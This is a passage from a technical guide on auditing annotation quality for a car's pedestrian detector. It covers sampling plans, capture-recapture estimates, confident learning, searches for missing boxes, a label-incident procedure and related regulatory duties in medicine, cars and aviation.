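The Poisson approximation gives the chance of exactly *k* errors as e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!, where *m* is the expected number of errors in the sample. If 1% of the batch is wrong, *m* is 2. Adding up the chances for 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors gives 86%. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

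| Errors in the batch | Expected errors in 200 labels | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 98% |
| 1% | 2 | 86% |
| 2% | 4 | 43% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% |
| 4% | 8 | 4% |

This plan separates batches with 1% errors from batches with 4% fairly well, but it is too weak for the carmaker's 2% limit on missing boxes in training images, since a batch exactly at the limit passes 43% of the time. Inspecting 390 people and still allowing only 3 errors reduces that chance to 5%. The contractor then needs an error rate well below 2% to pass reliably, since a batch with 1% errors passes 45% of the time and one with 0.5% passes 87% of the time.

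The chance that an accepted batch is good depends partly on what the contractor usually delivers, so the percentages in the table don't give it on their own. If half of the contractor's batches have 1% errors and half have 4%, about 95% of the batches that pass the 200-label plan have 1% errors. If only one batch in ten has 1% errors and the rest have 4%, the figure is 69%.

Reviewers can often reach a decision without checking a full fixed-size sample. In double sampling, they inspect a small first sample and take a second only if the result is unclear. In sequential sampling, they decide after every label whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue, which saves the most checks when the batch is clearly good or clearly bad. Klie and colleagues tried both methods on text datasets with known errors, using a plan designed to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. For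 a set of news sentences, 6.4% of which had an error, a fixed plan needed 585 checks and sequential sampling needed 92 on average. For film reviews with 2% errors, between the two levels, the fixed plan needed 682 checks, sequential sampling still needed about 462, and the verdicts were inconsistent.

### How rarely dataset creators check

Publishers of research datasets seldom provide this kind of evidence. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported human annotation or validation. Only 18% of those with human annotation gave an error rate. The median rate was 6%, and half of the samples contained 200 items or fewer. The survey found no publication that justified its sample size statistically. Most sample sizes were a round number, such as 100 or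 200, or a percentage of the dataset.

With 200 checks and a true error rate of 5%, the estimate can be off by about 3 percentage points either way. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500 checks, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. 500 checks are enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within 2 points, but far too few for the carmaker. Even if all 500 labels were right, the upper confidence limit on the error rate would be 0.6%, three times the rate the carmaker allows for missing boxes in test images.

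The survey also rated overall quality management as subpar in about 30% of the works, though one researcher made all the ratings. The sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, so practice elsewhere is probably worse. Companies rarely publish their checks, so industrial projects may be better or worse than the surveyed works.

### People without a box

A reviewer who checks only existing boxes can find boxes that are in the wrong place or contain no person, but cannot find people who have no box. If the images show 10,000 people and labellers have drawn perfect boxes around 9,800 of them, a check of 3,000 boxes will find no errors. The carmaker could then conclude that the error rate is below 0.1%, when 2% of the people have no box.

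The same problem exists in medicine, where the figures published from the radiologist's review of ChestX-ray14, mentioned earlier, gave the share of positive labels that were correct but did not measure missed findings. Suppose a dataset marks 500 of 10,000 scans as showing a nodule, and a radiologist confirms 450 of them. The radiologist then checks 500 of the 9,500 negative scans and finds nodules in five, or 1%, which suggests that about 95 of the negative scans have nodules. The labels would then include 450 of about 545 scans with nodules, or 83%. But with only five errors in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 220, and the share included anywhere from 67% to 94%.

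For people in street images, the carmaker can have two reviewers search the same images independently. Suppose the first finds 900 people, the second finds 850, and 800 of these are the same people. The second reviewer found 800 of the first reviewer's 900, or 89%. If the second reviewer finds 89% of all people, the total must be about 850 / 0.89. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common:

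900 × 850 / 800 ≈ 956.

Together the reviewers found 950 different people (900 + 850 − 800), so about six are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

An overlap rule that is too strict inflates the estimate. If it fails to pair up 20 of the 800 people because the boxes differ slightly, the number in common falls to 780 and the estimate rises to 981. The reviewers also have to work separately. The workers who relabelled KITTI for Penquitt and colleagues could see the points that earlier workers had placed. This helps them find more objects but rules out this kind of estimate.

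The chance error in the estimate is only about five people either way, but the error can be much larger when both reviewers tend to miss the same people. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each reviewer finds 95% of the 900 who are clearly visible and 30% of the 100 who are dim. Each then finds about 885 people, with 821 in common, and the formula gives 954. Together they have found 949, so the carmaker would expect only five more, when 51 are missing, 49 of them dim. The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find a person whether or not the first reviewer did. Here the second reviewer is more likely to find the people the first one found, because those people were probably easy to see.

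Separate estimates for clear and dim scenes would solve this problem. In the dim scenes, each reviewer finds 30 of the 100 people, with nine in common, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 9 = 100. But separate estimates don't help with people whom neither reviewer can see, or whom both leave out because of the same rule. The second reviewer should therefore use different evidence, such as the lidar recording, and should know the label target as well as the guideline. Even then, the carmaker should treat the estimate as a minimum.

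### Reviewers who make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the reviewer's verdicts are correct. TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organisations in text, shows how wrong that assumption can be. According to a survey by Klie and colleagues, its creators checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but researchers who later inspected all the items found 23.9%. The two teams must have judged the items differently, because sampling error is too small to explain the gap. If the true rate were 6.7%, a random sample of 300 would rarely miss it by more than 4 percentage points, and if it were 23.9%, the sample should have contained about 72 errors instead of 20. The survey uses this case to argue for larger samples, but checking 3,000 items in the same way would not have helped.

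If a reviewer recognises a share *s* of the wrong labels and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the correct ones, the measured error rate is

*s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*),

where *e* is the true rate. With *s* = 70% and *f* = 1%, a true rate of 2% looks like 2.4%, which is close enough. But a true rate of 0.2% looks like 1.1%, because nearly all the reported errors are then the reviewer's own. A second person should therefore confirm every reported error before it counts against the contractor.

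This doesn't help with errors that the first reviewer overlooked. If reviewers recognise only 70% of wrong labels, 3,000 checks that find no errors give an upper limit of 0.14% instead of 0.1%, and the carmaker needs about 4,300 to reach 0.1%. It can measure the detection rate, *s*, by planting errors in the sample. A reviewer who finds 47 of 50 deleted boxes has an estimated detection rate of 94%, though the true rate could be as low as 85%. A cautious carmaker would use the lower figure and check about 3,500 people. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as a missing box around a woman in daylight, would make the detection rate look too high.

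Reviewers should also draw their own boxes before they see the contractor's, because the contractor's boxes can sway them just as pre-labels sway labellers. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggesting a class for kitchen objects in the photo dataset COCO raised that class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points.

Low-quality review can introduce more label errors than it removes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* found this when it compared several ways for crowd workers to decide whether a box in KITTI contained a pedestrian. Asking 11 people "Is the object a pedestrian?" took about 38 seconds per box in total and introduced several hundred errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collecting more answers on disputed boxes, took 78 seconds and introduced far fewer errors.

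### Confident learning

When a batch has few errors, reviewers who check labels at random spend most of their time on correct ones. A search program is designed to rank the labels so that the wrong ones come first. Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a widely used method for class labels. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest it for the automatic label check on their driverless train.

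Suppose the carmaker has 10,000 crops from street images, of which labellers marked 2,000 as "pedestrian" and 8,000 as "no pedestrian". The method works as follows:

1. Divide the crops into five parts. Train a model on four parts, have it predict the fifth, and repeat until every crop has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. Otherwise the model could simply have memorised a wrong label.
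2. Calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the models give that class on crops with that label. Say it is 80% for "pedestrian" and 95% for "no pedestrian".
3. Assign each crop to a likely true class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. A crop with the label "no pedestrian" and an 85% probability of a pedestrian counts as a likely pedestrian. If the probability is 70%, the crop reaches neither threshold and doesn't count. With more than two classes, a crop can reach several thresholds, and the class with the highest probability wins.
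4. Make a table of labels and likely true classes, and scale each row up to the number of crops with that label.
5. Add up the estimated errors, and flag that many crops for review. Start with those where the probability of the given label is furthest below that of another class.

Step 4 might produce this table before scaling:

| Label | Likely pedestrian | Likely no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,200 | 12 |
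| No pedestrian | 60 | 6,000 |

Scaled up, the 12 become about 20 and the 60 become about 79, so the program would flag 99 crops.

Separate thresholds matter because models are usually less confident about some classes than others. If the average probability for "rider" is only 55%, very few crops would reach a single threshold of 80% and count as likely riders, so the search would find few riders with the wrong label.

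The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. It allows for labellers mistaking riders for pedestrians more often than for cars, but it treats every rider as equally likely to be mislabelled. This assumption fits poorly when labellers reliably box cyclists but leave out people on mobility scooters.

### Label errors in ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to search ten well-known test sets for label errors. Mechanical Turk workers then checked the flagged items, or a random sample of them for the two largest sets. Five workers judged each item, and its original label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

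| Dataset | Content | Flagged items checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
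| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items, but the rate ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet. A team that searches its own labels therefore can't predict how much time its reviewers will spend on false alarms.

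The error rates, which average 3.3%, are minimums because nobody checked the items that the program didn't flag. ImageNet had 44,560 of these. If 2% of them were also mislabelled, that would add 891 errors and bring ImageNet's error rate to 7.6%. A random check of a few hundred unflagged items would have shown whether a rate near 2% was realistic.

Some confirmed errors are not clear mistakes. Most workers preferred the label that the program suggested for only 1,428 of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet. In 597 cases most workers saw both the labelled object and the suggested one in the picture, and in 598 they reached no majority. These cases are as much a sign of rules or images that need attention as of careless labellers.

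### Searching for missing and misplaced boxes

Object detection needs other methods because a missing box has no label to check. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, use the loss, the penalty that a detector receives in training when its output differs from the label. Their detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its edges. The method adds the labellers' boxes to the proposals, sums the penalties from both stages for each region, and ranks the regions by the total. A region with a missing box gets a high penalty because the detector finds an object with high confidence where the label is background. A box drawn on empty pavement also gets a high penalty because the detector finds only background there, as does a shifted box because its edges differ from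 those the detector predicts.

The researchers tested their method on real labels by checking the 200 most suspicious regions in each dataset. They found label errors in 15.5% of these regions for the driving dataset BDD, 47.5% for KITTI and 24.5% for COCO. They did not know the total number of errors in each dataset, so they could not calculate what share of them the search found. The low figure for BDD may partly reflect good labels, as the team had kept only daytime images in clear weather.

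The way a program ranks possible label errors determines which ones reviewers see. In KITTI, 75 of the 96 errors in the top 200 were boxes with no visible object, often where a passing bus had hidden a person for a few frames. None of the 96 was a missing box, although KITTI has many. COCO's top 200 also contained only one missing box. When the team restricted the search to regions without a labelled box, 61% of the top 200 in COCO contained an unlabelled object. The carmaker should therefore make a separate list for each kind of error and spend the most review time on unlabelled people.

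Driving data offer further clues because each person appears in many frames and on several sensors. A programmer can write rules such as these:

- A person with a box in frames 10 and 12 should have one in frame 11.
- A pedestrian should not move at 100 km/h.
- A cluster of lidar points the size of a person should have a box in the camera image.
- A box's height should match its distance. With the example's camera, a 1.7-metre adult 24 metres away is 71 pixels tall, so a 20-pixel box at that distance needs a second look.

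A box that breaks a rule may still be correct. The 20-pixel box could mark someone lying in the road, so a person should review such boxes instead of letting a program delete them.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that finds likely labelling errors. A user names the quantities that matter, such as a box's volume or speed, and Fixy learns from existing labels which values are common. It builds a track for each object by linking human labels and model detections that overlap in the same frame or in successive frames. To find missing labels, it looks for plausible tracks made up only of model detections. In a public dataset from Lyft, the labellers had missed a truck within 25 metres of the car. A model had detected the truck consistently from frame to frame, so Fixy ranked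 the missing label as a likely error.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on the Lyft data and an internal dataset, both labelled by commercial companies. Fixy found up to 75% of the errors, and its suggestions were correct up to twice as often as those from hand-written rules. A search that found 75% of 100 missing people would still leave 25, more than the 20 that the carmaker allows in a test set of 10,000.

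### How much a search can find

Measuring what a search misses requires knowing the correct labels. Full relabelling provides them but is very expensive. Chan and colleagues did it for a much smaller street dataset. Penquitt and colleagues used their new labels for KITTI, COCO, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC to compare several search methods.

They found that a simple method worked best. They ran the general detector Grounding DINO on each image, listed the detections that matched no original label, and ranked them by confidence. In the table, precision is the share of flagged regions that contained a label error, and recall is the share of all errors that the search found. The first column is the experts' estimate from sampled images, which was given earlier for KITTI and Cityscapes.

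| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels | Precision of the search | Recall of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 57% | 62% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 37% | 54% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 38% | 51% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 28% | 44% |

The loss method had a precision of 21% and a recall of 25% on KITTI, though it ran on a different detector, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Reviewing every unmatched detection, however weak, would have found at least 98% of the errors in each dataset. But at most about 2% of those detections were errors, so reviewers would have had to look at about 50 or more for each error they found.

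Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. They use the confidence threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which a team can't identify without the correct labels. Only one expert searched each sampled image, so the first column leaves out anything that the expert also missed. For KITTI, that column includes objects in the "don't care" regions.

The number of label errors found in an audit depends heavily on which people are counted. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* audited pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images by comparing the 896 original boxes with carefully made new ones. Outside the "don't care" regions, and with a minimum height of 25 pixels, it found 228 people without a box and 156 with an inaccurate one. Counting only people on whom the crowd strongly agreed reduced these numbers to 97 and 109, while including every visible person of any size raised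 them to 683 and 179. A carmaker using a public dataset's published error rate should check whether the rate covers people within its cars' braking distance.

A method that ranks a detector's suggestions can't find a person the detector never suggested. In the same audit, the full set of suggestions from the detector YOLOX included 186 of the 330 missing or inaccurate boxes, and the full set from Cascade R-CNN included 260. Without the minimum height, a search could miss up to 66% of the errors.

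### Errors that the model has learned

A model-based search finds a wrong label only if the model's prediction differs from it. When labellers make random errors, it usually does. In the earlier example, where labellers miss one pedestrian in five, the detector still assigns pedestrians about 80% confidence. The penalty is −ln(0.2), or 1.61, where the box is missing and −ln(0.8), or 0.22, where it is present, so the missing boxes go to the top of the list.

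If labellers leave out most members of a group, the order reverses:

| Share of the group without a box | Detector's confidence | Penalty where the box is missing | Penalty where the box is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | No boxes |

When four out of five wheelchair users have no box, the search flags the correct box on the fifth. A reviewer who applies the rule "a person on foot" will then delete it. If no wheelchair user has a box, the penalty is zero everywhere and the search finds nothing. The mathematical guarantee Schubert and colleagues give for their method therefore assumes random errors and, with two classes, requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong.

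Predicting each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts doesn't expose a systematic labelling mistake, because all the parts contain it. A more powerful model may even make the problem worse. Northcutt and colleagues compared image classifiers on test items whose labels people had corrected. Larger models such as NASNet matched the original, wrong labels more often than the small ResNet-18 did, and the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes better.

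Random errors in the training labels also weaken a search. Schubert and colleagues planted random errors in BDD and scored their search by F1, which combines precision and recall. The search scored 57 out of 100 with a detector trained on the original labels, but 36 when the training labels had errors of the same kind.

The carmaker should therefore search with at least one model that has never trained on the contractor's labels. This probably helped Grounding DINO in KITTI. But an outside model has its own gaps. The general detectors, for example, failed to label riders. If two models both overlook a group, the search will not flag its missing labels. Fixy has a similar weakness because it learns which values are normal from labels that may already leave people out.

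### A checking plan for the pedestrian detector

Schnitzer and colleagues make human review of a sample and an automatic search separate requirements, so success in one can't make up for failure in the other. The carmaker in the example can adopt that principle and check its labels in this order:

1. **Acceptance sample.** For each batch, reviewers label random images with about 390 people from scratch, using video and lidar. They then compare their boxes with the contractor's. If more than three people lack a box, the batch goes back. This step comes before any search, so the result reflects the contractor's work.
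2. **Search.** A program applies the rules for frames and sensors to every image and lists the confident detections of two models that have no box. Neither model has trained on the contractor's labels. Reviewers work down the list until fewer than one suggestion in 20 is an error, and a second person confirms each correction.
3. **Rare groups.** Reviewers look at every image that may show a group from the hazard analysis. They find these images with text prompts such as "person in a wheelchair", notes from the recording drivers, and the staged scenes, where the carmaker knows who was there. If all 60 wheelchair users in the staged scenes have a box, the share that labellers miss in such scenes is probably below 5%.
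4. **Final sample, for the test set only.** After all the corrections, new reviewers label random images with about 2,500 people. The test set passes if at most one of them lacks a box. Even if reviewers find only 95% of the missing boxes, a test set at the 0.2% limit would then have about a 5% chance of passing.

At 44 seconds a box, the final sample takes about 31 hours, plus the time for studying video and lidar. It is also strict enough that a test set that still lacks boxes for 0.05% of people, a quarter of the limit, has only about a 65% chance of passing.

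Suppose labellers missed 100 of the 10,000 people in the test set. They missed 50 through random lapses. Another 30 were dim figures, and 20 were riding mobility scooters, which nobody had put on the list for step 3. The batch passes the acceptance sample, as a batch with 1% errors does nearly half the time. The search then finds 40 of the lapses, nine of the dim figures and two of the scooter users. The reviewers have corrected 51 errors and may think the labels are good, but 49 people still have no box, which is more than twice the limit.

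The final sample covers a quarter of the people, so it should contain about 12 of those 49, and the test set fails. If five of the 12 are on mobility scooters, the carmaker has also found a systematic label error that neither model detected. It can add scooters to the guideline, search for them by name and have labellers recheck all the night scenes with lidar.

The carmaker then needs a fresh random sample, because reviewers have already corrected the images in the first one. It should repeat the test only after finding and removing the cause of the failure. A test set exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If a later check finds such a fault in labels the carmaker has already accepted, the carmaker has to handle it as a label incident.

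## Handling labelling errors found after acceptance

Suppose the pedestrian detector is in use on the road, and an engineer reviewing a recording notices that it failed to detect a man in a wheelchair. The engineer looks up similar images in the training data and finds that labellers drew no boxes around the wheelchair users in them. This is a label incident, meaning a labelling error, or a group of errors with one cause, found after the carmaker has accepted the labels.

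A team can respond by adding the missing boxes and retraining the model, a routine that Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. A company finds wrong predictions or labels in a product in use, sends them back for relabelling, retrains the model and releases it again. This is a good way to improve a detector steadily, but it doesn't include deciding whether the cars already sold are safe in the meantime or investigating why the labels were wrong. A team that overwrites the old labels also destroys the evidence it would need to do either.

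### The procedure

| Step | What happens | Who decides | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report and log | The finder files the image, the label and the version numbers | Data manager | The error could be critical |
| 2. Preserve | The data manager locks the labels, guideline, detector and test report as they are | Data manager | Someone has already changed or deleted them |
| 3. Judge the harm | Safety engineers assume that every label of this kind is wrong and work out what the car would do | Safety lead | A detector in use learned from the labels or passed a test with them |
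| 4. Stop releases if needed | The carmaker holds new software and decides what to do about cars already sold | Executive responsible for product safety | An accident may be connected, or the law requires a report |
| 5. Search | Reviewers look for every label with the same cause | Data manager | The number exceeds a limit in the quality criteria |
| 6. Find the cause | An investigator from outside the labelling team asks why the error arose and why the checks missed it | Safety lead | Other products could have the same fault |
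| 7. Correct | Labellers fix the test set, then the validation and training sets | Guideline owner for the rule, data manager for the labels | Reviewers disagree about the right label |
| 8. Retest | Testers run the released detector on the corrected test set | Test lead | The detector fails a limit that it passed before |
| 9. Retrain | Developers train a new detector on the corrected labels | Head of development | Retraining doesn't cure the fault |
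| 10. Compare | Testers run both detectors on the same test set and report each group separately | Test lead | The new detector does worse for any group |
| 11. Record | The carmaker updates the safety case and tells everyone who relied on the old result | Safety lead | A customer or authority disputes the new result |
| 12. Close | The safety lead confirms that the error no longer occurs in new batches | Safety lead | The same error comes back |

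Most reports will end at step 3. If one box is a few pixels too wide, the data manager can log it and correct it in the next version of the dataset.

The first four steps should take days, because a full search can take weeks and the cars stay on the road during it. The safety engineers can judge the harm without knowing how many labels are wrong, by running the released detector on the staged scenes from the test track, where the carmaker knows who was present. If the detector finds only 4 of the 60 wheelchair users there, the carmaker has enough evidence to treat the incident as class A, the class for errors that could make the car hit someone.

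If labelling errors have caused a detector to miss wheelchair users, the carmaker should hold the next release. Switching off automatic emergency braking in cars already sold would probably do more harm than good, because the driver is still responsible for braking and the system still protects most other people in the road. The carmaker can warn owners about the fault while it works on a correction. A driverless taxi with the same detector should stop operating, because nobody in it would brake for a wheelchair user the detector missed.

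### Tracing labels to cars

To find out which cars have the fault, the carmaker needs lineage, a record that connects each label to everything made from it. The record needs to include each label's batch number, guideline version, labeller ID and the name of any model that drafted it. It also needs to include the dataset version each detector was trained on, the test set version behind each test report, and the detector version in each software release.

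In the example, the training data now consist of 60 batches of 10,000 images. The records show that the old rule, "a person on foot", applied to 24 of these batches and to the whole test set. The released detector was trained on only those 24 batches, so it had no labelled examples of wheelchair users. A successor still in development uses all 60. The carmaker can therefore limit its search of the training data to 240,000 images and list the cars with the released detector in minutes. Without the records, it would have to search all 600,000 images and treat every detector as suspect.

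Team-NB and IG-NB's questionnaire for medical device manufacturers covers version control for training, validation and test data, records of the datasets used for each model, and whether the manufacturer can reproduce its test results. For aviation, the JARVIS project's *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026) also recommends version control.

Keeping an old version takes little storage, because it can be a list of images and labels, without copies of the images. Privacy can be a bigger obstacle. Team-NB and IG-NB also ask what happens when a patient withdraws consent. If the manufacturer deletes the patient's scan, it can no longer reproduce the old dataset exactly, but it can at least record how many items it removed and from which version.

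### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Reviewers check 2,000 random images from the 24 old batches and find 12 wheelchair users, none of whom has a box. That is 0.6 per 100 images, or about 1,440 across the 24 batches. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 2,500, and the range would be wider if many of the images came from the same drives.

The carmaker also searches the old batches with text prompts and the drivers' notes, and finds 1,150 wheelchair users without a box. It can use the random sample to estimate what share of such people the search found. If the search found 9 of the 12 in the sample, or 75%, the total is about 1,150 / 0.75, or 1,530, which is close to the first estimate. But 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 43% to 95%, so between about 70 and 1,500 wheelchair users could still be missing from the list.

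The cause of the error may also affect people other than those in the first report. The words "on foot" in the rule exclude someone on a mobility scooter and, if a labeller reads them literally, someone lying in the road. If the investigation in step 6 shows that the rule was at fault, reviewers have to go back to step 5 and search for these people too.

### Eighteen types of error

An investigator can use a list of known error types as a starting point. Saeeda and the same research group provide one for driving data in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. Between October 2024 and April 2025, they held 19 interviews with 20 experts, each lasting at least two hours. Two researchers then coded about 1,050 passages from the transcripts and arrived at 18 types in three groups:

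| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, missing feedback loop, privacy or compliance omissions, missing edge cases, selection bias, unsynchronised or uncalibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class, badly drawn boxes, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, errors caused by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between labellers, ambiguous instructions, labellers who don't know the purpose, misaligned hand-offs, limited review and logging, lack of common standards, mismatches between sensors |

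The list includes both faults in the labels, such as a wrong class, and faults in the process, such as a misaligned hand-off. An investigation normally starts with the first kind and works back to the second. In the wheelchair incident, the missing boxes are an omitted edge case. The labellers followed the rule, so retraining them would not help. The investigator traces the rule to a misaligned hand-off, in which the contractor's project manager took it from an order that did not state the detector's purpose.

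The investigator also has to explain why nobody corrected the rule. Suppose a labeller asked about wheelchairs in the second week, and a supervisor replied "leave them out" without telling the carmaker. This is a missing feedback loop, one of the two completeness errors that the interviewees mentioned most often. Rewriting the rule will fix the labels for wheelchair users, but unless the carmaker also sees labellers' questions, the next gap in the guideline will go uncorrected too.

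Four practitioners reviewed the list: a safety expert at a carmaker, a machine-learning engineer at a supplier, and a perception expert and a director of customer services at companies further down the supply chain. The safety expert compared it to a "failure-mode catalogue" like those used in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail, why, and with what result. The study's summary attributes this comparison to practitioners in general, but only the safety expert made it. All four worked in Europe. The study did not test whether the list helps anyone find a cause faster or more reliably.

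FMEA usually also ranks failures by severity, but the 18 types have no such ranking yet. An expert at a supplier suggested adding a matrix of severity and probability, and the researchers plan something similar. Safety work also calls for caution with the list because the researchers started with 64 codes and dropped those that came up three times or fewer. A rarely mentioned error can still be deadly, so an investigator should be free to conclude that the cause is not on the list.

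### Relabelling or excluding

The carmaker can relabel the 1,150 images in the training set or remove them. Removing them would stop the detector from learning that wheelchair users are background, but it would not teach the detector that they are people. It would also discard the labels for everyone else in those images. Adding the missing boxes would take about 14 hours at 44 seconds a box, so relabelling is better here.

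Exclusion makes more sense when nobody can recover the right label. For example, a medical dataset's labels might come from reports that the hospital no longer holds, for a finding that no one can confirm or rule out from the image alone. Developers who need to train before relabelling is complete can also temporarily exclude suspicious areas by marking them as ignore regions.

About 380 wheelchair users in the old batches probably still have no box, far more than the limit of 2% of each group. Because three quarters of the wheelchair users now have a box, the detector's training penalties are highest where one is missing. A second search can use these penalties to look for the missing boxes.

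Even if this second search finds 360 more people, the carmaker can't easily prove that it has met the 2% limit. Reviewers would have to find about 150 wheelchair users in random images and confirm that every one has a box. At 0.6 wheelchair users per 100 images, they would have to check about 25,000 images. It is more practical to accept some doubt about the training labels and put the effort into the test set, which will show whether the retrained detector finds wheelchair users.

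The carmaker has to add the missing boxes to the test set, because excluding wheelchair users would leave the detector untested on them. The corrected images also have to stay out of the training data, even if they would be useful there.

### Restating the old result

The carmaker should correct the test set first. It needs the corrected result to decide what to do about cars on the road, and without it developers can't tell whether retraining has worked. Suppose the reviewers add boxes for 100 wheelchair users, and testers run both detectors on both versions of the test set, counting people within 40 metres:

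| Detector | Test labels | People missed | Wheelchair users missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Old | 149 of 9,900 (1.5%) | Not measured | 200 |
| Released | Corrected | 243 of 10,000 (2.4%) | 94 of 100 | 194 |
| Retrained | Old | 158 of 9,900 (1.6%) | Not measured | 298 |
| Retrained | Corrected | 160 of 10,000 (1.6%) | 2 of 100 | 200 |

The hazard analysis allows the detector to miss up to 2% of people, so the released detector passed a test it should have failed. The carmaker has to issue a corrected report that replaces the 1.5% miss rate with 2.4% and names both versions of the test set, and send it to everyone who relied on the original report.

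The original 1.5% can't be fairly compared with the retrained detector's 1.6% because it leaves out wheelchair users. Comparing them would make the new detector look slightly worse. On the old labels, the retrained detector also seems to raise about 50% more false alarms, because 98 of its 298 are wheelchair users it correctly found. The carmaker should use results from the corrected test set to choose between the detectors, since only results from the same version are comparable.

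The comparison requires a working copy of the released detector. If the carmaker hadn't kept one, it would know only that the detector had missed between 149 and 249 of the 10,000 people, or 1.5% to 2.5%, so it couldn't tell whether the detector had met the limit.

Two misses out of 100 don't prove that the retrained detector is good enough for wheelchair users either, since the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. To show that the rate is below 2%, the carmaker would need about 315 wheelchair users in the test, with no more than two missed. Staging more scenes is probably the quickest way to reach that number.

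### The Udacity dataset

Thousands of students were using a driving dataset from Udacity, an online education company, to build an open-source self-driving car when Roboflow (2020) reported errors in its labels. Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools, said it had checked all 15,000 images by hand and found problems in 4,986 of them (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. Some boxes were duplicates, were far too large or contained no object.

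There were 217 images that showed cars, trucks, street lights or pedestrians but had no labels. A developer can't distinguish such an image from a correctly labelled empty road by its labels, because neither has any. Roboflow's corrected version, *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020), has 97,942 labels and still includes 1,720 images without any. A labelling tool can avoid this confusion by requiring labellers to confirm that an image is empty.

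Roboflow published the corrected labels and asked users to switch to them. It could do little more, because programmers had already made about 1,800 copies of the original on a code-sharing site, and nobody had a list of the models trained on those copies. Roboflow's warning that poor training data can lead to deaths is reasonable, but it did not link any accident to the dataset. Roboflow also did the count itself. It does not give the share of pedestrians without a label, so the result can't be compared with the carmaker's limits.

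### Recalls and investigations

There is little public evidence of recalls or field corrections caused by wrong labels. A recall notice has to explain what a product does wrong and how the manufacturer will fix it, but it doesn't have to describe the training data. A failure described as "the software may not detect a pedestrian" could result from a labelling error, a shortage of night images or a fault in the camera.

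One US investigation does mention labelling, though apparently of a different kind. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been examining how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. Claims Journal (2026) reported in March that the number of crashes under investigation had risen from four to nine. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that "data and labeling limitations" had prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA said they may have been undercounted.

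These seem to be labels on crash records, so the case is not evidence that wrong training labels caused a crash. It is still relevant to step 5, because a company that can't find similar events in its own records can't establish how many people a fault has affected, whatever caused the fault.

### Duties in medicine, cars and aviation

Medical device makers can handle a label incident under a procedure they already have. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, requires them to find the cause of a fault, act to stop it recurring, check that the action doesn't make the device less safe, and review whether it worked. EU device law has separate rules for reporting serious incidents and corrections to devices in use. Retraining can also require outside approval. Team-NB and IG-NB warn that a learning system's performance may change so much that it needs a new conformity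 assessment before sale. A manufacturer should therefore ask its notified body early whether the retrained version needs one, and warn hospitals about the fault before that version is ready.

In the car industry, ISO 26262 requires developers to analyse how a change could affect safety before they make it. A new dataset version should go through the same process as new code, since either can change when the car brakes. EU type-approval law also requires a manufacturer whose vehicles present a serious risk to take corrective measures and inform the authorities immediately. In aviation, EU rules class changes to a certified design as minor or major according to their effect on airworthiness. A retrained model could fall into either class, so the applicant has to assess how the new model behaves as well as how many labels were corrected.

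### Corrective action and reporting under the AI Act

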